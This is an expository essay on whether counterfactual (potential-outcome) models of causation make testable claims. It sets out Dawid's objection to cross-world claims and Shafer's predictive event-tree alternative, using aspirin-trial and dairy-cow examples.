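# Do Counterfactual Models of Causation Make Testable Claims? Dawid's Objection and the Replies

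## Potential outcomes and the problem of the missing comparison

Counterfactual models of causation are statistical models that define the effect of a cause by comparing what happened when the cause was present with what would have happened without it. Epidemiologists, economists and other researchers use them to judge whether a drug, a school programme or a law made a difference. Only one of the two outcomes being compared ever occurs. If a person with a headache takes an aspirin, no one can observe how the headache would have gone without it. In 2000 the British statistician Philip Dawid argued that parts of these models are metaphysical, meaning that no observation could count against them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland and the statistician Donald Rubin all defended the models. Much of the dispute is about which parts cannot be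 tested, and in what sense.

### Two outcomes for each person

In a hypothetical trial of aspirin, researchers recruit a very large number of people with headaches and toss a coin for each one. People whose coin lands heads take an aspirin, and the rest go without. An hour later the researchers record Y = 1 for each person whose headache has gone and Y = 0 for everyone else. The people are the *units* of the trial, and aspirin and no aspirin are the two *treatments*.

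A counterfactual model assigns each person two *potential outcomes*. Y1 is the value Y would take if the person took aspirin, and Y0 is the value it would take if the person did not. The difference Y1 − Y0 is the *individual causal effect*. Since each potential outcome can only be 0 or 1, there are four types of people.

| Effect of aspirin on the person | Y0 | Y1 | Y1 − Y0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0 | 1 | 1 |
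| Harmed | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| None: recovers either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None: recovers neither way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the simplest version of the model, both values are fixed before the coin lands. Höfler (2005) points out in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that the model can also allow for real chance by giving each person a probability of recovery under each treatment.

An effect in this sense is always relative to an alternative, as the statistician Paul Holland emphasized in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Aspirin might have an effect compared with taking nothing but not compared with ibuprofen. A unit is a person at a particular time. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in the textbook chapter *Causality*, call it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the same person on two occasions as one unit, since the person may have become less sensitive to aspirin or may have started with a worse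 headache.

### Why one of the pair is always missing

Once a person has taken the aspirin, researchers can observe that person's Y1 but never their Y0. Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers cannot observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, so they cannot observe the effect of the treatment on that unit.

In some cases we seem to observe both outcomes, as when someone flicks a light switch on and off. Holland replied that we can claim to see both only if we assume that the room would have stayed dark had nobody touched the switch. We would lose confidence in that assumption if the light had been flickering by itself all evening. Laboratory scientists routinely make similar assumptions. They assume that a piece of equipment responds today as it did yesterday, that an earlier test did not change it, or that two specimens are alike in every way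 that matters. Careful work can make such assumptions plausible, but Holland counted them as untestable. With headaches they are not even very plausible, because tomorrow's headache may be milder than today's.

The statistical way round the problem gives up on the individual and aims at the *average causal effect*, the mean of Y1 − Y0 over the whole population. It relies on a small piece of algebra:

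mean of (Y1 − Y0) = mean of Y1 − mean of Y0

The left side contains both outcomes for each person, which nobody can ever observe together. The right side contains only the mean of Y1 and the mean of Y0, which can come from different groups of people.

This requires two assumptions. The first, *consistency*, is that a person's observed outcome equals the potential outcome under the treatment that person actually received. It can fail, for instance, when "aspirin" covers both a weak tablet and a strong one. The second is that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Imbens and Rubin give an example in which this fails. Two people with headaches are in the same room, and one of them will keep the headache unless the other takes an aspirin and stops complaining.

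*Ignorability*, also called no confounding, is the assumption that who gets the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Assigning treatment by coin toss is the standard way to secure it. Consistency implies that the recovery rate among the aspirin takers is the mean of Y1 in that group. Ignorability implies that this mean is the same as the mean of Y1 in the whole population, apart from sampling error. The same reasoning gives the mean of Y0 from the people who went without aspirin, and subtracting it from the mean of Y1 gives the average effect.

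Suppose instead that people choose for themselves. Half have mild headaches, of which 50% clear up without aspirin and 80% with it. The other half have severe headaches, of which 10% clear up without aspirin and 40% with it. The average effect is 30 points. But if everyone with a severe headache takes aspirin and nobody with a mild one does, 40% of the takers recover against 50% of the others, and aspirin looks harmful. Researchers who cannot assign treatment at random therefore often use a weaker assumption, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out alongside the plain one. It requires that treatment is as good as random among people who are alike in recorded respects, such as the severity of the headache. It also requires some takers and some non-takers in every such group, and in this example neither group has both.

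### Potential yields and potential outcomes

Jerzy Neyman introduced the notation in 1923, long before Holland named the problem, in a paper on crop trials that appeared in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He imagined one urn for each variety of crop. Each urn holds one ball for every plot in the field, labeled with the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. When the experimenter draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others, because each plot can grow only one variety in the trial.

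Neyman's formula for the uncertainty of a comparison between two varieties contained the correlation between their yields on the same plot. He saw that there was no direct way to estimate this correlation, because the two yields are never observed together. He advised setting it to 1, which sometimes makes the uncertainty look larger than it is.

Half a century later, Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) addressed studies without random assignment. Rubin recommended randomising whenever possible, but held that carefully controlled data from other studies were a reasonable and often necessary substitute. Holland and many others speak of "Rubin's model" because of this paper and the series that followed it.

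According to Morgan and Winship's *Counterfactuals and Causal Inference*, the name "potential outcome" goes back to Neyman's potential yields. Epidemiologists more often say "counterfactual", a word that came from philosophy. Rubin has avoided it for two reasons. When researchers are designing a study, nobody has been treated, so neither outcome is contrary to fact. When they are analysing the results, the potential outcomes they recorded are facts. On the stricter usage, Y1 and Y0 are both potential outcomes, and only the one for the treatment the person did not receive is *counterfactual*. The choice of word slightly affects the argument, because "potential outcome" suggests something researchers could have observed, which is true of each outcome before treatment, while "counterfactual" suggests something out of reach, which is true of one of them afterwards.

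### What 30% and 60% leave open

Suppose that in the aspirin trial, 30% of the people who went without aspirin recovered within the hour, compared with 60% of those who took it. Suppose also that the trial is large enough to treat both figures as exact. The average causal effect is then 30 percentage points.

It is tempting to conclude that aspirin helped 30% of people and made no difference to the rest. The figures do not support that. Everyone who would recover without aspirin belongs either to the group that recovers either way or to the group that aspirin harms, so those two groups together make up 30% of the population. Everyone who would recover with aspirin either recovers either way or belongs to the group that aspirin helps, so those two groups make up 60%. Subtract one total from the other and the people who recover either way drop out:

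share helped − share harmed = 30%

The 30 points are the share of participants helped minus the share harmed. The harmed share can be anywhere from 0 to 30%, and the helped share is 30 points higher, from 30% to 60%.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the general rule, which produces the same limits. The harmed share cannot exceed the smaller of the recovery rate without the treatment (30% here) and the non-recovery rate with it (40%). He illustrates this with a website test in which half the users click on the old version of a page and half click on the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker. More data of the same kind would not help, because random assignment gives no information about how the two potential outcomes are related, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*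 (2024) explains. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes this point as commonly misunderstood.

Researchers can get a single figure for the share of people helped by adding an assumption. *Monotonicity* is the assumption that the treatment harms nobody, so Y1 is at least Y0 for every unit. Under monotonicity, aspirin helps exactly 30% of people. If Y0 and Y1 are statistically independent, it helps 42% (70% of 60%) and harms 12% (30% of 40%). The trial data are consistent with both answers, and Dawid's objection starts from this fact. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) calls assumptions like independence untestable and the conclusions that rest on them unreliable.

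### Observable, identifiable, falsifiable

Nobody can observe an individual effect, but this does not imply that every claim about individual effects is untestable, because being observable, identifiable and falsifiable are different properties.

A quantity is *observable* if someone could record it directly. For a person who took aspirin, Y1 is observable, but Y0 and the difference between Y1 and Y0 are not.

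A quantity is *identifiable* if data of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, fix its value uniquely. In Kallus's precise definition, this means that every possible distribution of potential outcomes that would have produced the data gives the same value for the quantity. The definition assumes unlimited data, so a larger sample would not make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable. In the aspirin trial, the average effect is identifiable because all these distributions give 30 points, but the harmed share is not, because it can take any value from 0 to 30% depending on the distribution.

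A claim is *falsifiable*, or testable, if some possible observation would conflict with it. The term applies to claims, not to quantities. Dawid, like the philosopher Karl Popper, calls a claim *metaphysical* if it fits every possible observation. Such a claim can still be meaningful.

Take the claim that aspirin harms 40% of people. It concerns a quantity that is neither observable nor identifiable, and yet the trial refutes it. Aspirin can only harm someone who would have recovered without it, and only 30% of people would. (The refutation does lean on consistency and ignorability, and a stubborn defender of the 40% could give up one of those instead.)

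The trial results are consistent with the claim that aspirin harms 10% of people. Strictly speaking, the claim is falsifiable, since a trial in which only 5% recovered without aspirin would have refuted it. But if the recovery rates are 30% without aspirin and 60% with it, no further trial of this kind can show whether aspirin harms 10% or 20% of people. So a claim can be refutable and still be one of a range of rival claims that the data can never distinguish.

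### One world or two

The claims that cause the trouble are *cross-world claims*, which are about how outcomes under two incompatible treatment assignments go together, such as Y0 and Y1 for one person. "Ten per cent of people would recover without aspirin but not with it" is a cross-world claim, and no assignment of aspirin would let researchers observe both outcomes for the same person. A *single-world claim* is about what would happen under one assignment. Researchers could in principle test the single-world claim "If everyone took aspirin, 60% would recover" by giving everyone aspirin. The average effect is defined as an average of differences within persons, but it equals a difference between two single-world averages, so a trial can estimate it.

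Wang and colleagues make much the same distinction, but call the two kinds of question "interventional" and "counterfactual". They borrow an example in which the answers are far apart. Someone offers you $10,000 if you call a coin toss correctly. You call heads and lose. Calling heads rather than tails makes no difference to your chances, so the interventional effect of the call is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

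Dawid doubts that someone deciding whether to take an aspirin needs an answer of the second sort. In his lecture slides *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is* (2020), he describes a headache trial much like this one and asks whether Holland's fundamental problem affects causal inference in general or only an approach that starts by assigning each person two potential outcomes.

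## Dawid's objection: claims that no observation could refute, or that are not needed

In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), Dawid objected that nobody can check assumptions about counterfactuals against observation, even though a researcher's conclusions may depend on them. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the paper with seven commentaries. According to Höfler, the statistician David Cox thought Dawid had gone much too far, while Glenn Shafer thought he had been too mild. Dawid returned to the subject in *Counterfactuals: Help or hindrance?* (2002), an invited comment on a paper by Maldonado and Greenland, and summarized the whole argument in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004).

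The 2004 version begins with a person who has a headache. Y1 is how long the headache lasts if the person takes aspirin, and Y0 is how long it lasts otherwise. Dawid counts each as observable and meaningful, since the person can take the tablet, or go without it, and time the headache. But no conceivable measurement would give Y1 − Y0, which he calls a theoretical term "with no physical counterpart".

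This step proves little by itself, because scientists use many quantities that they cannot measure directly, and a trial can estimate the average of these differences. The argument depends on Dawid's next claim, that two models can make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe and still imply different things about Y1 − Y0.

### Two models of one trial

In the aspirin trial, 30% of people recovered without aspirin and 60% recovered with it. Here are two models of the population.

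| Share of people | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Helped by aspirin | 30% | 60% |
| Harmed by aspirin | 0% | 30% |
| Recover either way | 30% | 0% |
| Recover neither way | 40% | 10% |
| **Recover without aspirin** (harmed + either way) | 30% | 30% |
| **Recover with aspirin** (helped + either way) | 60% | 60% |

The trial results fit both models. Under Model A, aspirin harms no one and makes no difference to 70% of people. Under Model B, it changes the outcome for 90% of people and makes it worse for a third of those.

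The models also differ on what caused past recoveries. In the aspirin group, 60% of people recovered. Aspirin caused a person's recovery if that person would not have recovered without it. Under Model A, aspirin helped 30% of the group and another 30% would have recovered anyway, so aspirin caused half of the recoveries. Under Model B, none of the people who recovered would have done so without aspirin, so aspirin caused all of the recoveries.

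The two models predict the same recovery rates for every further trial of aspirin against no aspirin. Dawid says that such models "could never be distinguished on an empirical basis in any circumstances".

That is slightly too strong for Models A and B as they stand, because researchers can record other facts about people. Suppose a fifth of the participants have mild headaches, and 90% of these people recover in each arm of the trial. Then at most 10% of them would fail to recover without aspirin and at most 10% would fail to recover with it, so at least 80% would recover either way. Under Model B nobody does, so this result would refute it. But aspirin might still harm anywhere from none to 10% of the people with mild headaches, and the trial can't show how many. Researchers would avoid this problem completely only if they recorded enough about each person to make the outcome under each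 treatment certain. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, calls this "the very special situation of complete determinism".

### The correlation that no data can fix

Dawid's own example, in the 2014 paper, uses the time a headache takes to go away instead of a yes-or-no outcome. Y is the logarithm of that time. It follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ1 among people who take aspirin, mean μ0 among people who don't, and variance σ² in both groups. A large trial can estimate all three numbers.

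A counterfactual model of this kind needs a fourth number, the correlation ρ between Y1 and Y0 across people. If ρ = 1, the people whose headaches would be unusually long without aspirin are exactly the people whose headaches would be unusually long with it. If ρ = 0, knowing someone's Y0 tells you nothing about their Y1. The mean of Y1 − Y0 is μ1 − μ0 whatever ρ is, but the variance depends on ρ:

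variance of (Y1 − Y0) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The variance is 0 if ρ = 1 and 4σ² if ρ = −1. The data contain no information about ρ, as with Neyman's two yields on one plot.

Suppose that μ1 − μ0 = −1 and σ = 1. The trial data would then look exactly the same in every row of the table below.

| ρ | Variance of Y1 − Y0 | Share of people whose headache aspirin prolongs | Average of (duration with aspirin ÷ duration without) |
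|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 2 | 24% | 1.00 |
| −1 | 4 | 31% | 2.72 |

The last column follows up a warning in Dawid's 2020 slides. The mean of a ratio, unlike the mean of a difference, depends on ρ. Depending on ρ, the same data imply that aspirin on average cuts a person's headache to about a third of its length, leaves the length unchanged, or nearly triples it. A researcher who published one of these figures would be publishing a result that depends on their choice of ρ. The ratio of the two *mean* durations is 0.37 in every row, and a trial can easily estimate it.

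The model in the 2000 paper gives an intuitive way to think about ρ. As Höfler describes it, the model has an average effect of the treatment, an effect of the individual, and an interaction between the two. The effect of the individual, such as a tendency to have long headaches whatever the treatment, cancels when we subtract Y0 from Y1. The interaction, which is how a particular person responds to a particular treatment, does not cancel. A trial shows how much people vary in total but not how much of the variation comes from each of these two parts, so researchers who divide it differently get different variances for Y1 − Y0.

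### Assuming the same effect for everyone

Researchers can remove the disagreement by assuming *treatment-unit additivity*, that the treatment changes the outcome by the same amount for every unit. There is then no interaction, so ρ = 1. Since Y is a logarithm, aspirin would shorten everybody's headache by the same proportion. But Dawid calls constraints of this kind "equally arbitrary and unfalsifiable", since the trial gives no more support to ρ = 1 than to the alternatives.

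The assumption has a long history in the analysis of field trials. In 1935 Neyman interpreted "no effect of treatment" as an average effect of zero over the plots in the experiment. As Dawid recounts, Neyman showed that on this interpretation the usual statistical test was unbiased for a simple randomised experiment. For more complex designs, such as the Latin square, in which each treatment appears once in every row and column of the field, the test was unbiased only if additivity held. Its use in these designs thus seemed to depend on a condition that Dawid calls unknowable.

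Neyman's rival Ronald Fisher had a stricter hypothesis, that the treatment made no difference to the yields at all. One might read this as the claim that Y1 = Y0 for every plot. Dawid replies that any test we can perform checks something weaker, such as whether all the observed yields could have come from one distribution. He thinks this weaker claim is a perfectly good meaning of "no treatment effect", and that potential outcomes made the question harder than necessary.

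Additivity is not always unfalsifiable, though. It implies that outcomes vary equally in the two groups, so a trial in which the aspirin takers varied much more than the others would count against it. Additivity is false in the yes-or-no version of the aspirin trial, because a person's effect there can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the average could not be 0.3 if everyone had the same effect. Monotonicity is the assumption that gives a single answer in that case, and the answer is Model A. Dawid's charge does hold for his own example, in which the variances are equal. The data then fit ρ = 1 and ρ = 0 equally well, so anyone who prefers ρ = 1 must have some other reason.

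### Jeffreys's law

Dawid argues that if two models disagree only about something nobody can observe, they should lead to the same inferences. He bases this on what he calls *Jeffreys's law*, the principle that if no evidence could ever tell two theories apart, we do not need to tell them apart.

The principle comes from his work on forecasting. Suppose one forecaster gives every toss of a coin a 50% chance of heads, and another gives the early tosses slightly different chances, which approach 50% quickly enough as the tosses go on. On the criterion of falsification that Dawid uses for probabilities, no sequence of tosses, even an infinite one, could refute one forecaster's model without refuting the other's. This is harmless, because with enough data the two forecasters make essentially the same predictions. Dawid and Vovk (2009), in *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, study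 several kinds of forecasting with a similar property. If two forecasters predict the same events and either is doing a satisfactory job, their predictions will be similar in the long run.

No trial comparing aspirin with no aspirin can distinguish model A from model B, but one implies that aspirin caused 50% of the recoveries among the treated and the other implies that it caused all of them. More data would not bring the two figures closer together. Dawid writes that this behaviour is "in strong defiance of both Jeffreys's law and common sense".

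I think this is the step that a defender of counterfactuals has most reason to resist.

In forecasting, Jeffreys's law is a fact about predictions that mathematicians can prove in particular settings. Models A and B obey it because they make identical predictions about every such trial. To show that they violate the law, Dawid has to extend it from predictions to all conclusions, including those about Y1 − Y0. The extended law is a view about what scientific models are for. It will appeal to people who share Dawid's wish to keep science free of metaphysical concepts, but not to someone who thinks there is a fact about whether aspirin cured a given headache, even if nobody can find it out.

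### Three grades of claim

In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Dawid sorts claims by what it would take to refute them, and he does not treat all untestable claims alike.

- A claim is *physical* if a measurement that we could make now, or could at least conceive of making, might contradict it. "60% of people recover with aspirin" is physical.
- A claim is *potentially physical* if nothing could refute it at present but something might after an advance in theory or experimental ability. In 1800, a claim about the chemical composition of the stars was of this kind.
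- A claim is *fundamentally metaphysical* if logic alone rules out any refutation, whatever advances we make.

Dawid admits that the boundaries are not always clear. Popper held that a coin has a *propensity*, a real physical tendency to land heads on a particular toss. Dawid classifies claims about propensities as fundamentally metaphysical, though he says he could understand someone who called them potentially physical. But he calls some statements in potential-outcome theories "indubitably, fundamentally metaphysical". A better instrument could not make these statements testable, because a person cannot both take a tablet and not take it on the same occasion.

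His definition of the middle grade leaves room for a reply, because it allows for advances in theory as well as in measurement. If scientists had a very well-tested theory that predicted exactly how long any headache would last from facts about the person and the treatment, they could observe Y1, calculate Y0 and subtract. They would then have evidence about the difference without having measured it. So if headaches are deterministic, "aspirin shortened this headache by an hour" might belong to the middle grade, the potentially physical. If headaches are partly a matter of chance, the reply fails, because even a perfect theory would give only probabilities for Y0.

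### Responses fixed in advance

Dawid uses *fatalism* to mean the view that a unit's response to each treatment is settled before anyone applies a treatment. On this view, the person with the headache has a Y1 and a Y0 just as they have a height and a blood type, and taking the aspirin only reveals one of the two responses. According to Dawid, the conception behind potential-outcome models is that both responses "are real and coexist".

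The assumption is easy to miss in a *structural model*, where an equation gives the outcome as a fixed function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. The simplest one for the headache is Y = μ + E, where μ is μ1 or μ0 depending on the treatment and E stands for everything else that affects the headache. The equation describes two bell curves, one for each treatment, but to read an individual effect off it, we also have to suppose that E would have had exactly the same value if the person had decided differently. Specifying a separate distribution of Y for each decision doesn't require this supposition. It also allows the headache's length to depend on chance events after the person takes the tablet, in which case there may be no fact beforehand about how long it will last.

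*The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (2024) connects Rubin's model to an old philosophical dispute about the principle of *conditional excluded middle*. In the aspirin example, the principle is that either the headache would have gone if the person had taken aspirin, or it would not have gone if they had. Robert Stalnaker accepted the principle and David Lewis rejected it. Someone who thinks that the headache might have gone and might not have, with nothing to settle which, has a reason to side with Lewis and to doubt that an untreated person has a definite Y1.

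A counterfactual model that gives each person only a *chance* of recovery under each treatment is not fatalistic in this sense, but the ambiguity remains. The aspirin trial fits both a population in which everyone's chance of recovery rises from 30% to 60% and Model A, in which everyone's chances are 0 or 100%. A single person's chance of recovery on a single occasion is a propensity, which Dawid also regards as metaphysical.

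### Unobservable terms as instruments

Dawid accepts some terms that refer to nothing observable. He thinks probabilities are such terms, and he tests them only indirectly, through what they imply about long runs of observations. In one of his examples, a mint produces many coins and someone tosses each one many times. A statistician can give every coin its own probability of heads and treat these probabilities as "instrumental fictions" that help organise expectations about the tosses.

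Dawid likewise accepts unobservable terms in causal models if researchers use them "in a purely instrumental fashion" and treat only the conclusions about observable quantities as meaningful. Such terms can simplify the mathematics. So a researcher may write down Y1 and Y0, give them a joint distribution and do whatever algebra is convenient, as long as observations could bear on the final result.

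Jeffreys's law suggests checking this by changing the unobservable part of the model and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The average effect of 30 points passes because it is the same under Models A and B, but the claim that "aspirin caused half of the recoveries among the treated" is true under Model A and false under Model B, so it fails. Dawid warns that it is often harder than people expect to avoid giving meaning to terms that correspond to nothing observable. He agrees that research with potential outcomes has been very valuable, but mostly credits the researchers' good intuition, which he thinks succeeded in spite of the framework. He adds that even strong intuition may not always separate meaningful claims from "scientific nonsense".

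### Unnecessary or untestable

These points create a dilemma for anyone who uses the joint distribution of Y1 and Y0. Any conclusion a researcher draws from such a model is either the same for every joint distribution that fits the observable facts or different for some of them.

1. If it is the same, the researcher could have reached it from the separate distributions of Y1 and Y0, without pairing them up. The pairing is unnecessary.
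2. If it is not the same, the conclusion depends on an assumption about the pairing that the data cannot check.

The either/or is a reconstruction, but both complaints are Dawid's own. His 2020 slides call arguments that use potential responses "unnecessary" and "potentially misleading".

The objection that the pairing is unnecessary is the weaker of the two, since plenty of useful mathematics is unnecessary in this sense and Dawid himself grants that unobservable terms can make the work easier. To justify dropping the models on this ground, he needs an alternative that works about as well, and he proposes one based on decision theory. The objection that some conclusions depend on an uncheckable assumption is more serious, because readers of a study might think the data had shown such a conclusion.

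Dawid objects to cross-world claims, which concern how many people aspirin helps or harms, how much its effect varies from person to person, and how many of the recoveries it caused. The trial can refute a few of these, such as the claim that aspirin harms 40% of people, but it cannot show which of the rest are true. He does not object to single-world claims, which include the claim that 60% of people would recover if everyone took aspirin, the average effect, and any other comparison between the distribution of outcomes with aspirin and the distribution without it.

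Dawid also limits the objection to questions about what a treatment will do. He concedes that some form of counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable for questions about what caused an outcome that has already happened, though he thinks people underestimate how hard it is to do well.

On standard decision theory, a patient who wants the headache gone compares a 60% chance of recovery with a 30% chance under both models. The choice between Models A and B could still seem relevant to a doctor who cared above all about not harming patients, and who might prescribe aspirin happily under Model A but hesitate under Model B. Pearl and others have proposed a way of choosing treatments for individual patients that departs from the standard theory. Dawid calls their approach "dangerously misguided" in his response, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023).

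## Shafer's case for prediction as the foundation

Dawid made an exception for questions about what caused an outcome that has already happened, where he thought some counterfactual reasoning was unavoidable. Glenn Shafer, a statistician at Rutgers University, did not want to build on counterfactuals even there. He wrote one of the seven commentaries on Dawid's 2000 paper, and *Curriculum Vitae for Glenn Shafer* lists a 1997 London lecture called "Causality is not Counterfactual".

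Shafer makes his case most plainly in a short comment for epidemiologists, *Comments on “Estimating Causal Effects” by Maldonado and Greenland* (Shafer 2001, in print 2002). George Maldonado and Sander Greenland had explained the counterfactual approach, and the editor asked Shafer, who rejected counterfactuals as a foundation, to explain the difficulties he saw. He used the example of a mother who tells her child that a jacket would have prevented a cold. The child may object that nobody could have predicted the result of wearing the jacket, and that perhaps the result was not determined. Besides, if the child could have worn the jacket, the child and other people could also have acted differently in other ways that affected the child's health.

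Shafer allowed that a treatment might have a well-defined average effect on a population even if its effects on individuals are not well defined, because other influences may average out. He criticized advocates of counterfactuals for insisting that individual effects are well defined too.

Shafer proposed to define causes by prediction instead. In the strong sense, A causes B if a consistently reliable method predicts that B will happen if we do A and will not happen if we don't. In a weaker sense, A causes B if A raises the probability of B, provided that B consistently happens more often with A than without it, whatever else is going on.

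The predictive question comes at a different time from the counterfactual one, though the two can look alike. The predictive question comes before someone chooses whether to take aspirin, and is about what will happen under each option. The counterfactual question comes after the person has taken it, and is about what would have happened otherwise. By then the moment before the choice is in the past, but in Shafer's phrase it will "never be in the subjunctive". If nobody could have given more than a probability for what would happen without aspirin, and the person then takes it, there is no answer as to what would have happened without it.

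Maldonado and Greenland had cited the philosopher David Lewis for the definition of causation that statisticians use. Shafer replied that Lewis had "repeatedly disavowed" this interpretation of his work in conversations with him and other statisticians, but he cited no published disavowal. His claim is believable for individual effects, since Lewis rejected the principle that would guarantee every untreated person a definite Y1. Shafer added that Lewis and his students had since worked on an empirical understanding of causality that would fit the predictive approach. That is more debatable, because Lewis kept analysing causation in terms of counterfactuals.

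### Event trees and Nature

Shafer needed "nobody could have predicted" to mean that nobody ever could have, not just nobody alive today. He had worked out this meaning in his 1996 book *The Art of Causal Conjecture* and gave a shorter version for lawyers in *Causality and Responsibility* (2000).

An *event tree* is a diagram of what can happen next. Each point is a *situation* that the world may be in, and the branches below it are the possible next steps, exactly one of which must happen. A path from top to bottom is one complete history. Paths that have separated never rejoin, because a situation includes how the world got there. An action, such as taking a tablet, is a step from one situation to a later one.

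Different observers can draw different trees for the same events. Shafer imagines an ideal observer, whom he calls *Nature*, who sees everything a human-like witness could conceivably see and predicts everything a human-like scientist could conceivably predict. Nature's predictions are never wrong, but Nature moves through time as we do and may be unable to tell which of several possible things will happen. If Nature cannot predict B beforehand but can predict that B will happen if I do A, then my doing A causes B.

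Nature in this sense predicts events but does not make them happen. Shafer (2000), in *Nature's Possibilities and Expectations*, objects to statisticians who talk as if Nature rolled dice and then acted on the result. He argues that once we have said Nature can predict no better than if there were dice, pretending that there are dice adds nothing. In his view, what causes what does not depend on whether God, blind chance or chaos settles the course of the world. He wanted causality to be objective without resting on "some untestable metaphysics of determination".

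### A tree for one headache

In the aspirin trial, 60% of people recovered with aspirin and 30% without it. In one tree that Nature might have, some headaches are about to pass whatever anyone does, and Nature can recognise them before the person takes aspirin or goes without. For every other headache, recovery is a chance event that comes after this choice, and Nature can give only a probability for it.

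| What Nature sees before the choice | Share of people | Probability of recovery with aspirin | Probability of recovery without aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A headache about to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Any other headache | 90% | 56% (5 in 9) | 22% (2 in 9) |
| **Everyone** | 100% | 60% | 30% |

Suppose Ann has a headache that is about to pass. She takes aspirin and recovers. "She would have recovered anyway" is true because Nature could have predicted, before she chose, that she would recover without aspirin.

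Ben has one of the other headaches, and he also takes aspirin and recovers. Before he chose, Nature gave him a 22% chance of recovering without it. It is still true that he had this chance, but on Shafer's view there is no further fact about whether he would have recovered without aspirin, because the chance event that would have decided this never took place.

Of every 100 people who take aspirin, 60 recover, and 10 of those would have recovered without it. A counterfactual model in which both potential outcomes are fixed gives each of the other 50 a definite outcome without aspirin, Y0. In Nature's tree they have no definite Y0, so the number of recoveries caused by aspirin has no exact value. The average effect is still defined, because aspirin adds 1/3 to Nature's probability of recovery for 90% of people and nothing for the other 10%, an average of 30 percentage points.

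Predicting in this way is different from guessing people's outcomes from their choices. If mainly people with severe headaches take aspirin, a forecaster who knows only who took it may expect the takers to do worse. The effect is the change in Nature's probability when the person acts. Severity does not distort it, because Nature knows how severe the headache is before the person chooses.

Shafer's rule has a counterintuitive result in the $10,000 coin toss, where you call heads and the coin lands tails. If the coin was already lying covered on the table when you called, Nature could have seen it, and calling tails would certainly have won. But if the toss came after the call and Nature could not predict it, the rule implies that there is no answer to whether calling tails would have won. Most people would say that it would have, since the call could not affect the coin. An event tree can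 represent this lack of influence only by giving the coin the same 50% chance after either call, which does not imply that the coin would have landed the same way. Shafer could reply, as with the jacket and the cold, that the person tossing might have moved differently if you had called differently, but this is less convincing for the coin.

### Valid trees and causal trees

Researchers build their trees from experience, without access to Nature's tree. Shafer calls such a tree *valid* if its predictions are always correct, even if it leaves open possibilities that Nature can rule out. He calls a tree *causal* only if it is Nature's own tree or a correct simplification of it.

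Shafer's example is a cow called Bessie. When he feeds her silage, she gives 7 or 5 gallons of milk, equally often, and when he feeds her hay, she gives 5 or 3. He can't predict which amount she will give, but Nature can, having seen something that morning. On half the days Bessie will give 5 gallons whatever she eats, and on the other half she will give 7 with silage and 3 with hay.

Shafer's records would look the same if silage added 2 gallons every day:

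| Nature's tree | Kind of morning (half of days each) | Milk with silage | Milk with hay | Effect of silage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafer's version | Feed makes no difference | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| | Feed matters | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Alternative | Good | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| | Bad | 5 | 3 | 2 |

So Dawid's problem of two models that fit the same data arises again in the cow example. The difference is that in both versions, Nature sees a sign in the morning that settles what will happen under either feed. A farmer who found the sign could check which version was right by sorting the mornings and trying both feeds on mornings of each kind. In Dawid's terms, the claim that Bessie would have given 5 gallons anyway is then potentially physical, since an advance in knowledge could make it testable. Shafer in effect takes a reply available to defenders of counterfactuals, that a good enough theory could predict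 the missing outcome, and makes the possibility of such a theory a condition for that outcome to exist.

Shafer's approach still leaves some claims untestable. Someone could refute the claim that Nature cannot predict whether Ben will recover by finding a way to predict it, but failed attempts cannot refute the claim that Nature can predict it, because a better attempt might succeed. Shafer says of someone with a merely valid tree, "Nature knows more than me, but I may never find it out." So a doctor who knows only that Ben had a 22% chance cannot tell whether the question about him has an answer that nobody knows or has no answer.

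Nature also does not always have a probability for what will happen. Shafer imagines a society in which 75% of girl scouts and 25% of other girls finish 12 years of school. Half the girls are scouts, so 50% of all girls finish. If a campaign enrolled 90% of girls in the scouts, the share finishing might rise to 70%, or the society might keep limiting it to 50%. The result might also depend on who controls school budgets and on many other things that follow no stable pattern. Shafer advises an individual mother who wants more schooling for her daughter to encourage her to join the scouts. But if every mother did this, the society would change and the old probabilities might no longer hold.

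### What remains of counterfactual talk

Nature can rule out things that we think possible, but if our tree is valid, Nature never allows what we know to be impossible. Learning more therefore cannot overturn a claim that something is impossible, and Shafer thinks this is why the law has kept a strict notion of cause. Suppose Bill hits Joe and knocks out a tooth. The blow made the loss inevitable, and the loss could not have happened without it. We can then say that Joe would have kept the tooth if Bill had not hit him, and someone could refute this only by showing that the tree was wrong.

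Near-impossibilities work almost as well as impossibilities. In 1957 Shafer's father paid a neighbour $300 because his cows had broken through a fence he was supposed to repair and eaten the neighbour's corn. Shafer writes that if his father had repaired the fence, the cows would have had perhaps a 1% chance of getting through. The predictive account can accommodate this ordinary counterfactual because the 1% is a probability that held before the fence gave way.

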